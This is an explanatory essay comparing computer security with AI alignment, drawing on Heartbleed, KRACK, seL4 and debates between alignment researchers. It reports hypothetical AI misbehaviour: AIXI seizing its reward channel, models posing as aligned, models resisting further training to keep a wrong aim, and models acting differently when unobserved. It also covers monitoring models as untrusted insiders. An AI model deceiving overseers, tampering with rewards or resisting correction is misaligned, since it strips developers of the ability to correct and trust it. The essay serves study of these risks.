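# Disanalogies between securing written software and aligning learned models

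## What is compared: securing software and aligning a trained model

Computer security means keeping computer systems doing what their owners want while other people try to make them do something else. The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* defines security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". AI alignment means making an AI model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Security has a long record of failure against determined attackers, and some writers on AI take this as a warning that alignment will be hard too. How far the warning applies depends on how similar the two jobs are. Security starts from a program that people wrote, while alignment starts from a network of numbers produced by training.

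### A program and its flaws

A program is a list of instructions. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read, and a computer carries out the instructions exactly as written, even when they have consequences the programmer never thought about. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.

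Heartbleed, a flaw that came to light in April 2014, is small enough to explain in full. It sat in OpenSSL, a free library of code that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Two computers on an encrypted connection can check that the line is still open by means of a "heartbeat": one sends a short message and the other returns it. The sender also states how long the message is. Lukas, in *Heartbleed*, a page of security notes, traces what went wrong. OpenSSL used the sender's stated length as the number of bytes to copy, without comparing it with the number that had arrived. In simplified form, the faulty instructions were these:

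```
n = length stated by the sender
copy n bytes of memory, starting at the message
send the copy back
```

The server normally returns the same bytes it receives, along with no other data. If an attacker transmits 5 bytes but states a length of 64,000, the server returns those 5 bytes plus whatever is in the next 63,995 bytes of its memory. According to CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, the leaked memory could include login details and secret keys, and an attacker could repeat the request until they obtained the secrets they wanted.

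The fix amounts to one added line that makes the program stop if n is larger than the message received. In its public notice, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the bug to "a missing bounds check" and told users to upgrade to a corrected version. *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) reports that the faulty versions had spread widely because security professionals had been urging developers to adopt newer encryption standards.

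Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, traces many well-known attacks to assumptions of this kind, which developers make without noticing. His example is the buffer overflow, which is roughly the reverse of Heartbleed. The attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. A careful attacker can use this to take control of the program. Other vulnerabilities come from plain errors or from how a local administrator has set up the system.

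Schneider thinks that removing every error is probably unachievable, since finding the next one eventually becomes prohibitively expensive. It is also not strictly necessary, because only flaws that a system's actual opponents can exploit do damage. But attackers keep developing new methods, so a flaw that is harmless today may become exploitable later. Designing an attack can take expertise, but its designer can package it so that almost anyone can launch it.

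### Accidents and opponents

Computer systems can fail by accident as well as through attack. In *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter of Google's book on security and reliability, Adkins, Huska and Barnason describe a power outage in March 2012 at one of the company's Belgian data centres. Investigators traced it to a cat that had damaged a nearby power supply. Reliability engineering deals with accidents like this, worn-out disks and bad updates, while security engineering deals with people who intend the damage and who will study any new defences and try again.

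This changes which defences work. Suppose that three servers hold the same data and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the two extra servers give excellent protection. But if an attacker has an exploit that works on the first server, it very likely works on the other two as well, because they run the same software, and the extra servers then add almost no protection. Schneider makes this argument against relying on simple replication, and adds that replicating secret data makes matters worse, because each copy is one more place to steal it from.

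Testing for security also differs from testing for reliability. For reliability, a flaw matters roughly in proportion to how often ordinary use triggers it. Normal software states the true length of its heartbeat messages, so ordinary traffic would hardly ever have triggered Heartbleed, and an operator who only counted crashes would have thought the server was working properly. But an attacker searches for the rare input that triggers the flaw and, after finding it, can send it every time.

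Adkins and colleagues describe the opponents in security as "first and foremost human (at least for the time being)". To explain the qualification, they point to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest announced in 2015 by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which seven teams' programs attacked one another without human control.

### How training produces a model

A learned model answers a question using numbers set by training, not instructions that someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with any given input.

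For a language model the basic exercise is to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly it is the next fragment of a word, which makes no difference here.) The model receives a passage and assigns a probability p to the word that really came next. The training algorithm turns this into a penalty, the loss, commonly L = −ln p. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.2 incurs about 1.6. The algorithm then works out, for every weight w in the network, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves it a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

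w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In this first stage, called pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The code that does all this can be surprisingly short. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits a complete method for training and running a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and remarks that "Everything else is just efficiency." A patient reader could learn how training works from those 200 lines in an afternoon, but would still have very little idea of what any particular trained model will do, because that depends on the documents it was trained on and the resulting weights.

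Fine-tuning is further training, after this first stage, on additional data to suit the model to a task or change its behaviour. Developers may give the model examples of the answers they want, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, often based on human ratings. Both methods make the same kind of adjustment to the same weights. To stop a model from helping with weapons, developers train it on relevant cases, test the result, and train again until the tests look satisfactory, rather than inserting a rule. A reader of the code can point to the line that repaired Heartbleed, whereas a repair by fine-tuning slightly shifts a vast number of weights, and developers find out what it did mostly by trying the model.

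The public uses models inside ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The surrounding code can have vulnerabilities like Heartbleed, in addition to any problems with the model itself.

### Three problems that are easy to run together

The oldest of the three is people attacking software. An AI company has servers, passwords and staff like any other company, and a thief who copies a model's weights off its machines has committed a familiar kind of break-in, even though weights are an unusual thing to steal.

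Misuse is harm that a person causes by getting a model to do what its developer forbids. This can happen without any code malfunctioning. The person may rephrase a request that the model has refused, or split it into smaller steps that look more innocent. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made such attacks harder, but that both methods still sometimes work.

The remaining problem is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. An aim here is a tendency to bring about some outcome across many different situations, whether or not the model has wishes or feelings. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training might produce the wrong aim. First, the reward may be a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the developers wanted. For example, if raters favour answers that sound confident, training will favour them too, whether or not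 they are true. Second, the model may learn a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended goal in a situation that training never covered.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate these risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which causes harm knowing that the developer did not intend it (they use "knowing" very broadly, to include even a bias instilled by training). They treat mistakes as a separate category. For example, a model running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. This case involves no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on it as on human error.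 They also warn that real cases will mix the categories. A misaligned model might, for instance, recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company.

The comparison with security fits misuse closely. The opponents are people who look for inputs the developer did not foresee, can share what works, and can change their approach after each repair. The defences carry over as well. Shah and colleagues propose to guard the weights, restrict who may use dangerous capabilities, watch for suspicious use, and have their own team attack the safeguards. A real attacker may put in far more effort than that team, so they would compensate by giving the team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

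Researchers disagree about how well the comparison fits misalignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, holds that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa, while others doubt that training a model creates an opponent at all. Shah and colleagues' plan at Google DeepMind allows for both possibilities. They would first try to train a model that has the intended goals. In case that fails, they would also treat the model as a company treats an untrusted insider, with limited access, logs and monitoring. The insider parallel is useful but strained in one respect, because an employee arrives with motives already formed, whereas whatever aims a model has come from the developer's own training.

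### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases whose success rate serves as the starting estimate for a new case. If 70 of a hospital's last 100 hip patients went home within a week, 70% is a sensible estimate for the next patient before anyone knows more about her. The estimate goes up if the doctors learn that she is thirty years younger than the usual patient, and down if they learn that she has a weak heart. Her red hair also makes her different from most of the others, but it doesn't change the estimate.

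A forecast about alignment that starts from security has the same form. The past cases are software systems that faced determined attackers. Few of them held out, so the starting estimate of success at alignment is low. It is hard to decide which systems belong in the class and what counts as holding out. A disanalogy is a difference between the two tasks that bears on the conclusion. It raises the estimate if it makes the developer's task easier than the software defender's was, and lowers it if it makes the opposition stronger. Most AI models run on a different kind of chip from most programs, but that difference alone should not change the estimate.

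The same difference can also help with one problem and hurt with another. Because more training changes a model's behaviour, a developer can correct a model that turns out badly, but other people can also train away the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues note that such safeguards are easier to remove and that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. Whether the difference helps or hurts can therefore depend on whether the forecast is about misuse or misalignment.

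Six differences are candidates for moving the estimate:

| Difference | Written software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a precise statement of what a system must and must not do | Programmers can write one for many programs, and can sometimes prove that the code meets it | Developers convey what they want through examples, ratings and ordinary language |
| Readability | People can read the source code line by line | The weights are numbers without labels, and researchers have to work out what they do |
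| Retraining and steering | Programmers edit the instructions | Developers can train the weights further, or steer the model by altering the numbers that pass through the network while it runs |
| Sampling | Testers run the program on chosen or random inputs | Developers can run one model on enormous numbers of prompts, staged situations among them, and count what it does |
| Strength of the searcher | The attackers have been people with tools | A future model may search for flaws better than any person |
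| Delivery of fixes | A fix protects a machine only after someone installs it there | A developer usually replaces the model on servers it controls, though copies that others have downloaded stay as they were |

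## Arguments over whether alignment faces an adversary

How much these differences matter depends on whether the developer faces an adversary. Software that handles money is a target for thieves from its first day online. A company training a model has no obvious adversary, at least until users arrive. Some writers conclude that alignment is a different kind of problem from security, while others think the model itself later becomes the attacker.

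### How a strong search strains a design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of the comparison. He argues that designing a very capable AI strains the designer much as designing a code that clever people will try to break does, because in both cases something is searching hard for possibilities the designer missed. He does not claim that an AI must be hostile. In *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital, he concedes that if everything goes right "the AI should not be an adversary", although he calls that a large "if".

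Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts to maximise the number it receives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control that number and use it to teach the agent useful behaviour. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would score higher by seizing the channel. Yudkowsky stresses that AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition requires, not malfunctioning. Its makers would have failed to look for the best-scoring option.

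In Yudkowsky's view, Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, made a similar mistake when he suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Both activities do reveal patterns that make data easier to compress, but the AI would score far higher by setting up machines that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The key would let it compress what had looked like noise into a few characters.

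There is a logical form behind these examples. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up. A cryptographer needs one design that survives every attack its opponents can think of, which is harder to find and harder to confirm. With d for a design and a for an attack:

bridge: there is a d such that d stands

code: there is a d such that, for every a, d survives a

The same "for every" appears in any prediction about an optimizer, a process that searches many options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Predicting that an AI with scoring rule f will choose action x means claiming that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every other action y open to it. If one overlooked y scores higher, the prediction is wrong, and the AI can find that y without any ill will.

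Yudkowsky puts this more bluntly in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue in which a security professional tells a philanthropist: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The professional explains that an ordinarily cautious programmer hides the password file, then encrypts it and hides the key. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version of each password that can't practically be reversed, so the system stays safe even if someone reads the file. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. For example, he wants them to build an AI that stops after a set amount of self-improvement and waits for approval, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve overnight.

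He thinks AI developers have an advantage over security engineers because they have some influence over what an AI will try to do, whereas a bank cannot decide what burglars want. The Arbital article therefore treats an AI that does not want to do harm as the first line of defence, with walls and monitoring as a backup. He considers this essential because he thinks humans cannot build the highest of his three grades of security, the kind that would hold against a superintelligence.

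### Getting what was asked for, or something else

Paul Christiano has called every alignment problem a security problem, but in the comments under the Arbital article he objected that Yudkowsky had conflated two worries. In one, a developer optimises a system for some measure X, gets X, and regrets it, as AIXI's makers would. In the other, the developer optimises for X but gets a system that pursues a different aim, Y. Christiano thought it sensible to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well. He found it "considerably more speculative" to assume that ordinary training, whenever it achieves something impressive, may produce a malicious superintelligence. He accepted that a system trained on X might pursue Y, but objected that Yudkowsky had asserted rather than argued that this resembles holding off an intelligent attacker.

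Yudkowsky answered both points. A developer who optimises for X has to foresee every way of scoring well on X, and so competes with the AI at searching. A rule against one bad outcome tends to produce the nearest bad outcome that the rule does not cover. He also thinks training normally yields Y. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but humans have to be taught to understand that criterion and feel no loyalty to it. This connects to security because a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y may deliberately pose as one pursuing X. A developer who has fixed every divergence they noticed then knows as little about the remaining ones as a programmer who has fixed every known security hole knows about the unknown ones.

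This supplies the argument Christiano asked for, but only for some systems. A spam filter that has learned the wrong rule is in a sense pursuing Y, but it will fail in the same places tomorrow as it does today. To masquerade, a system has to keep the same aim across situations, work out that its developers would correct it, and behave differently as a result. The comparison with security is weak for models that lack these abilities and gets stronger as models acquire them.

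Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the evolutionary example in a long critique of Yudkowsky in 2023. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and has very little direct control over what the brain learns. Training adjusts a model's weights, which hold the learned behaviour. He argued that people in the ancestral and modern worlds are therefore like two separately trained models, whereas the worrying case in AI is a single trained model that meets new situations. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments around a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote in 2025, offers a partial answer. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and then use it to train the language model, so they work through an intermediary, somewhat as evolution does.

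Christiano also objected that telling people to think like security engineers implies that the extra work is worth it. He thought many proposals for controlling AI would fail for more mundane reasons, such as making AI a hundred times as expensive, and he was mostly trying to fix those problems. He guessed that early cryptographers had been right to find something workable first and strengthen it later.

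Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, reads like a reply to this, though it is about a startup that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The founder plans to think about security once the prototype works. The security professional answers that nobody can add robustness later, and that building it in would take at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. She also warns against expecting much from a little good advice. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times as likely still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. But that argument assumes that the starting odds are terrible, which Christiano and Pope dispute in the case of AI.

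### Whether a 99% method stays at 99%

Pope's central point is that training has no adversary. If a security product stops 99 of the 100 attack methods in use, attackers switch to the one that works, and the product soon stops almost nothing. But if a training method produces a model with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not adapt to defeat the method, so the next run succeeds with the same probability. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution. He does expect attacks from users, who already coax chatbots into breaking their rules, but he saw no sign that chatbots themselves steer ordinary conversations toward breaking the rules.

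The 99% figure is hypothetical, and its meaning depends on what it counts. If it counts training runs, copying a model does not lower it. A million copies share the same weights, so there is a 99% chance that all of them are sound and a 1% chance that all of them are bad, with no sound copies to outvote them. Each new generation of models, however, is another run that could fail. If runs succeed or fail independently, the probability that 50 in a row succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

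If the 99% is instead the share of situations in which a given model behaves well, running more copies produces more failures. A million copies that handle one request each will produce about 10,000. A company could tolerate that many rude answers, but probably not that many wrong commands to a power grid.

Selection can also raise the failure rate without any plotting by the training algorithm. Imagine that developers train many candidate models, of which 1% are bad, and release those that pass a demanding test. Good candidates pass 20% of the time. Bad ones always pass, because they have learned whatever the test rewards. The share of bad models among those released is then

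0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

A test that passed every good candidate and caught nine in ten bad ones would reduce the share of bad candidates among those that pass to about 0.1%. So Pope's 99% can rise or fall under selection, depending on whether the test selects for good models or merely for good performance. It falls faster if someone is actively looking for failures, and how much faster depends on how strong their search is.

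Pope expects that developers could take a training method that works 99% of the time and get close to 100% by training several models and having them check one another. But models trained on similar data by the same method may fail for the same reason, as servers running the same software do. If even a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the chance that three models are all bad is about one in a thousand, compared with one in a million if they fail independently. The security professional in MIRI's dialogue makes the same objection to hiding seven keys in seven places on a disk, because someone who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

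Pope also compares alignment to raising children. Parents bring up children with decent values, and he argues that a manual telling them to treat this as a security problem would be absurd. People can also be decent without being able to resist every possible pressure. Enough pain or hunger could make anyone behave badly, and what matters is that good people try to avoid such situations. He thinks an AI could likewise learn to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. He seems right about avoidance, but the comparison with parenting is weaker than it looks, because evolution has prepared a baby's brain for human company, one badly raised adult can usually do only limited harm, and societies have locks and police for when upbringing fails.

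### When the model itself is the opponent

One reader of Pope's critique answered that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back", and that an intelligent model does. Pope replied that the laws governing training do not think back, but he agreed that a misaligned model would and that developers facing one should think like security engineers. The reader accepted this but argued that developers need the security mindset before there is any opponent, because they choose the training data and the measure of success, and in the reader's view most choices would produce a misaligned model.

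Pope thought the record was more encouraging. He cited work on RoBERTa, a language model, in which longer pre-training moved the model from exploiting shortcuts in a small set of examples towards using the general linguistic rule. By this point the two were disagreeing about how often training produces a model that works against its developers.

Pope's reply leaves open whether an adversary could appear partway through training. Developers train a model in stages, and an early stage might leave it with a wrong aim. *IABIED Book Review* notes that such a model would have a reason to resist further training, because if its aim changed, it would no longer serve the old one. Developers would then face an opponent in the later stages, even though gradient descent has no intentions. Pope doubts that training tends to create such models. He thinks the arguments that it does rely on poor analogies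 with evolution and unproven assumptions about which solutions gradient descent favours.

Ben Pace had described the same danger in 2019, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He wrote that a badly made bridge normally just falls down, but a badly made AI might be like a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses, hides them until it is free to act, and then brings down all the other bridges too. He was especially worried about partial improvements in oversight. Suppose prison staff put prisoners to work around the building and start watching office block 17, so that they can reward good work there and punish plotting. Prisoners who were digging a tunnel in block 17 will move to block 18, and the staff will get more useful work but not a more secure prison. Pace thinks better tools for seeing inside a model could have the same result if they cover only part of what it does.

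Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan to treat a model like an untrusted insider, took a position between Pace and Pope in the comments. He wanted to avoid creating powerful adversaries, so he did not think a detector for bad aims would face a strong one. But if the detector failed by chance, such an adversary could arise, and the mistake would be hard to undo. Developers therefore need "very low rates of failure", which makes 99% less reassuring than Pope suggests. Shah added that he was assuming gradual progress and would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in capability.

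Another commenter replied that MIRI's position was closer to Shah's than Shah thought. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid having a powerful opponent, and thinks most of the difficulty is in avoiding one.

### Difficulties that do not need an attacker

Some of security's lessons concern organisations more than opponents. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post addressed to alignment researchers, collects several from a practitioner who had attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000. One client had the same cross-site scripting flaw every year, which let an attacker plant code in a web page that other visitors' browsers would run. Each year the client wrote a more elaborate filter against the latest attack, and the practitioner got past it because the client never adopted the proper fix, which is to convert user input into a form that browsers treat as plain text. The practitioner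 also found that support from an organisation's leaders was the best predictor of its rate of security flaws.

After years of work, the practitioner had found ways to rule out only about 80% of the types of flaw in web applications, and guessed that software security is orders of magnitude easier than alignment. This is one person's experience, without data that others could check, and extending it from web applications to AI is a judgement. The practitioner was also less committed to the parallel than the post suggests. In the comments, they called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before software security. A commenter pointed out that a few experts had known the right fix for cross-site scripting from the beginning, whereas nobody has one for alignment.

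Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the security comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), alongside comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors. Kraus (2025) summarises the security argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: defences must hold in every exotic case an intelligent adversary might exploit, and the safeguards on a superintelligence must do so even though the adversary could be the superintelligence itself.

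A space probe has no adversary. It is hard to build because engineers test it on Earth and usually cannot repair it after launch. The book predicts a similar problem for AI, since developers can only test their methods on systems too weak to be dangerous. A reactor is hard to control because its reaction can run away faster than operators can respond. If Pope is right that training creates no opponent, the comparison with security is much weaker, but the comparisons with probes and reactors still hold.

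Critics have answered all three. Kraus warns that comparisons are risky for a technology without a clear precedent, and doubts that there will be a clean break between systems safe enough to study and systems too powerful to correct. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each generation and use it to help align the next. *IABIED Book Review* contrasts the book's argument with Pope's objection that learned models tolerate changes that would wreck a rocket or a cipher. For example, researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. But this shows only that models tolerate accidental changes, not how they would respond to inputs chosen to make them fail. The review tentatively finds the book's case somewhat stronger than the replies.

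### What would count as evidence

Security researchers can usually tell when they have broken something, but Pope points out that alignment researchers often cannot agree on whether they have. For example, some had feared that gradient descent might produce self-reinforcing patterns that take over the search and direct it toward their own ends, and one forum contributor built a small simulation in which this happened. Another later raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real model, and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems are less prone to the problem. People still disagreed about what the two results meant.

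Good behaviour in ordinary tests cannot settle the dispute either, because an aligned model and one successfully pretending to be aligned would both show it. A better test would secretly record how often a model misbehaves when it has reason to think someone is checking, and compare that with how often it misbehaves when it has reason to think nobody is. If the rate were 1% in both cases, the misbehaviour would look like the impersonal failures that Pope has in mind. A model that misbehaved 0.1% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second would look like an adversary, especially if the gap widened as models became more capable.

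Correcting a model's faults offers another test of these views. Pope's view would gain support if training away a fault in some situations also removed it in situations the training didn't cover, and if this kept working in stronger models. Yudkowsky's and Pace's views would gain support if the fault kept reappearing in situations the training didn't cover, like the tunnel in block 18. AI agents attacked real systems several times in 2026. Such an attack fits Yudkowsky's claim about search even if the agent was only pursuing its assigned task too hard, but it supports his claim about masquerading only if the agent was hiding an aim of its own.

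## What can be specified and proved in software and in AI

Formal verification means writing a specification as mathematics and having a computer check a proof that a program meets it. AI developers would like to prove that a model does what its developer intends, but nobody knows how to express that mathematically. How much this hurts alignment depends partly on how much proofs have helped software, and most software has never been formally verified.

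### Three security properties

Heartbleed broke the rule of memory safety, which forbids a program to read or write outside the block of memory it is working on:

for every access a[i]: 0 ≤ i < length of a

Here a is a row of memory slots, the length of a is the number of slots, and i is the number of the slot the program is trying to access. Slots are numbered from 0, so a row of 5 runs from slot 0 to slot 4. In the simplified Heartbleed example, a 5-byte message filled slots 0 to 4, and the server then read slots 5 to 63,999 as well. The rule is the same for a bank's software as for a game, because it doesn't depend on what the program is for.

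A program can obey this rule and still give away secrets. In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a property for that problem, noninterference. In its simplest form, it requires that runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are:

for every p, s and s′: out(p, s) = out(p, s′)

Here p is the public input, s and s′ are any two values of the secret, and out is everything an outsider can see. Suppose a company's website stores salaries and shows staff the holiday calendar. The calendar page must look the same whether the director earns 50,000 or 500,000. A tester can't detect a violation from a single page view and has to compare two runs that differ only in the salary.

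Encryption cannot meet that standard. The ciphertext, which is the scrambled text an eavesdropper sees, has to depend on the message, or nobody could recover it. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali asked instead that the eavesdropper be unable to tell which message it contains. They turned this into a game. An attacker picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. Someone tosses a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1, encrypts m_b, and shows the attacker the result. The encryption is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time,

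Pr[attacker guesses b] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n)

Pr means probability, n is the length of the key, and ε(n) is a small margin over pure guessing. As n grows, ε(n) must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

The German Enigma machine fails this test. Arbital notes that its reflector, added in 1926, made the machine more complicated but also prevented any letter from being encrypted to itself. An attacker can therefore choose 200 A's as one message and 200 B's as the other. If the ciphertext contains an A, the message was the B's, and if it contains a B, the message was the A's. Assuming the 25 possible letters are equally likely, the ciphertext contains neither an A nor a B only about once in 3,500 messages.

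Proofs of indistinguishability usually assume that some problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, but a reader can see exactly which assumption the proof needs, and mathematicians can study that assumption.

### Writing down an intention

The same form for alignment might look like this:

for every situation s: M(s) is in A(s)

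M(s) is the model's response in situation s, and A(s) is the set of responses its developer would accept there. M is as exact as any program because it consists of the weights and the arithmetic that uses them, but A has no mathematical definition. A computer can check whether i is smaller than the length of a, but to find out whether a response belongs to A(s), someone has to ask the developer, who may never have thought about s, may answer differently next week, and may not know what the response would lead to.

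A developer can replace an informal requirement with a condition a computer can evaluate, such as "the reward model scores the response above 0.9". This condition is mathematical, but proving it would only establish the score, and a strong search can find high-scoring responses that the developer would hate.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates several difficulties with A. People have to decide whose wishes count, find out what those people want and what each action would cause, and keep up as the wishes change, perhaps because of the AI itself. He also warns against working out the intention afterwards, because almost any bad outcome can then count as "unintended". For example, if an AI had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers might have been delighted. If transformers later did great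 harm, a judge who looked only at consequences could call that AI misaligned.

Ordinary software has a version of this problem too, since nobody has written down everything the users of a word processor want from it. Security researchers made more progress by specifying narrower properties, such as memory safety and noninterference, which forbid certain events but leave open what the program should achieve. Some of what AI developers want also has this form. For example, ordinary code around a model can enforce the rule that it never transfers money without a signed approval, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow targets of this kind. But a model could obey that rule and still give terrible financial advice.

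### What proofs have bought

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undermine everything else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that a kernel of 8,700 lines of C does only what its specification allows. They wrote an abstract description of how the kernel should respond to every request, then a detailed one with all the data structures. They proved that the detailed description conforms to the abstract one, and that the C code conforms to the detailed one. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. If its assumptions hold, no request from a program can crash the kernel, trap it in an infinite loop or overflow a buffer.

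The proof also found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had already found. Most were typos, misread specifications and similar slips, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, the project found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Although self-reported, the comparison is useful because the same team wrote both kinds of code. If careful programming alone explained the lack of defects in the verified code, the unverified code should have had about as few.

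Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, independently tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs, and they translated each one with several compilers. If the translated programs gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning.

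CompCert, one of these compilers, has a proof covering its central part. Yang and colleagues found six silent errors in a section without a proof. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor. For example, CompCert assigned −44,432 to a 16-bit field with a minimum of −32,768, though the next tool in the chain caught the mistake. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs in the central part, where all the other compilers had them.

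These results took a lot of work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the kernel and the rest on tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2. If the kernel-specific effort grew in proportion to length, a program of a million lines would need more than 1,200 person-years. The real figure could be lower, because Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel to take only about 6 person-years, or higher, because larger programs have more parts that can interfere with one another. Changes to verified code can also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof.

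This helps explain why so few programs have one. The seL4 project calls its level of assurance "still unrivalled" for a kernel. Yang and colleagues add that verification tools could not catch many compiler errors because the relevant specifications were imprecise or missing. So although software can be specified and proved correct, developers have mostly not used this advantage. They may use it more if computers learn to write most of the proofs, but people will still have to decide what to prove.

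### What the proofs left out

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the layer connecting verified code to the network and disk, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in the specifications. One server crashed when half a request arrived, because its code relied on the operating system always delivering a client's request in one piece. Another bug could make a verification tool accept incorrect programs.

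A search of three research prototypes, lasting more than eight months, found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are the rules the computers use to stay in agreement. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern matches CompCert's. The proofs worked where they applied, and the failures came from nearby code and wrong assumptions.

The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi came through a gap between two proofs. Protected Wi-Fi networks used a "four-way handshake", an exchange of four messages by which a device and the network agree on a fresh key. Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke it when it was 14 years old and researchers had proved it secure. Normally a device mixes each packet of data with a keystream, a string of random-looking bits made from the key and a counter. The counter goes up with each packet, so the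 keystream never repeats. The attackers arranged for the device to receive one of the handshake messages again. The device then reinstalled the key it was already using and reset the counter, so it used the same keystream k for two messages:

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the ciphertexts c₁ and c₂ with ⊕ cancels the keystream, so an attacker who knows or guesses m₁ can work out m₂ without learning the key.

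*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptography blog post published the day the news broke, discusses how the KRACK attack was possible despite a formal proof. Vanhoef (2017), in slides titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, lists two properties that researchers had proved: the key stays secret, and the encryption is secure. The key did stay secret during the attack, but the encryption proof didn't help because the encryption needs a counter that never repeats with the same key, and the handshake let it repeat.

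Galois, a company that sells verification, says in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the KRACK attack did not invalidate the Wi-Fi security proofs, because they never covered the behaviour it exploited. That is true, but people who had heard that their Wi-Fi was "proven secure" might feel let down. Galois also admits that researchers are tempted to claim to have proved a whole protocol secure when they have proved something narrower.

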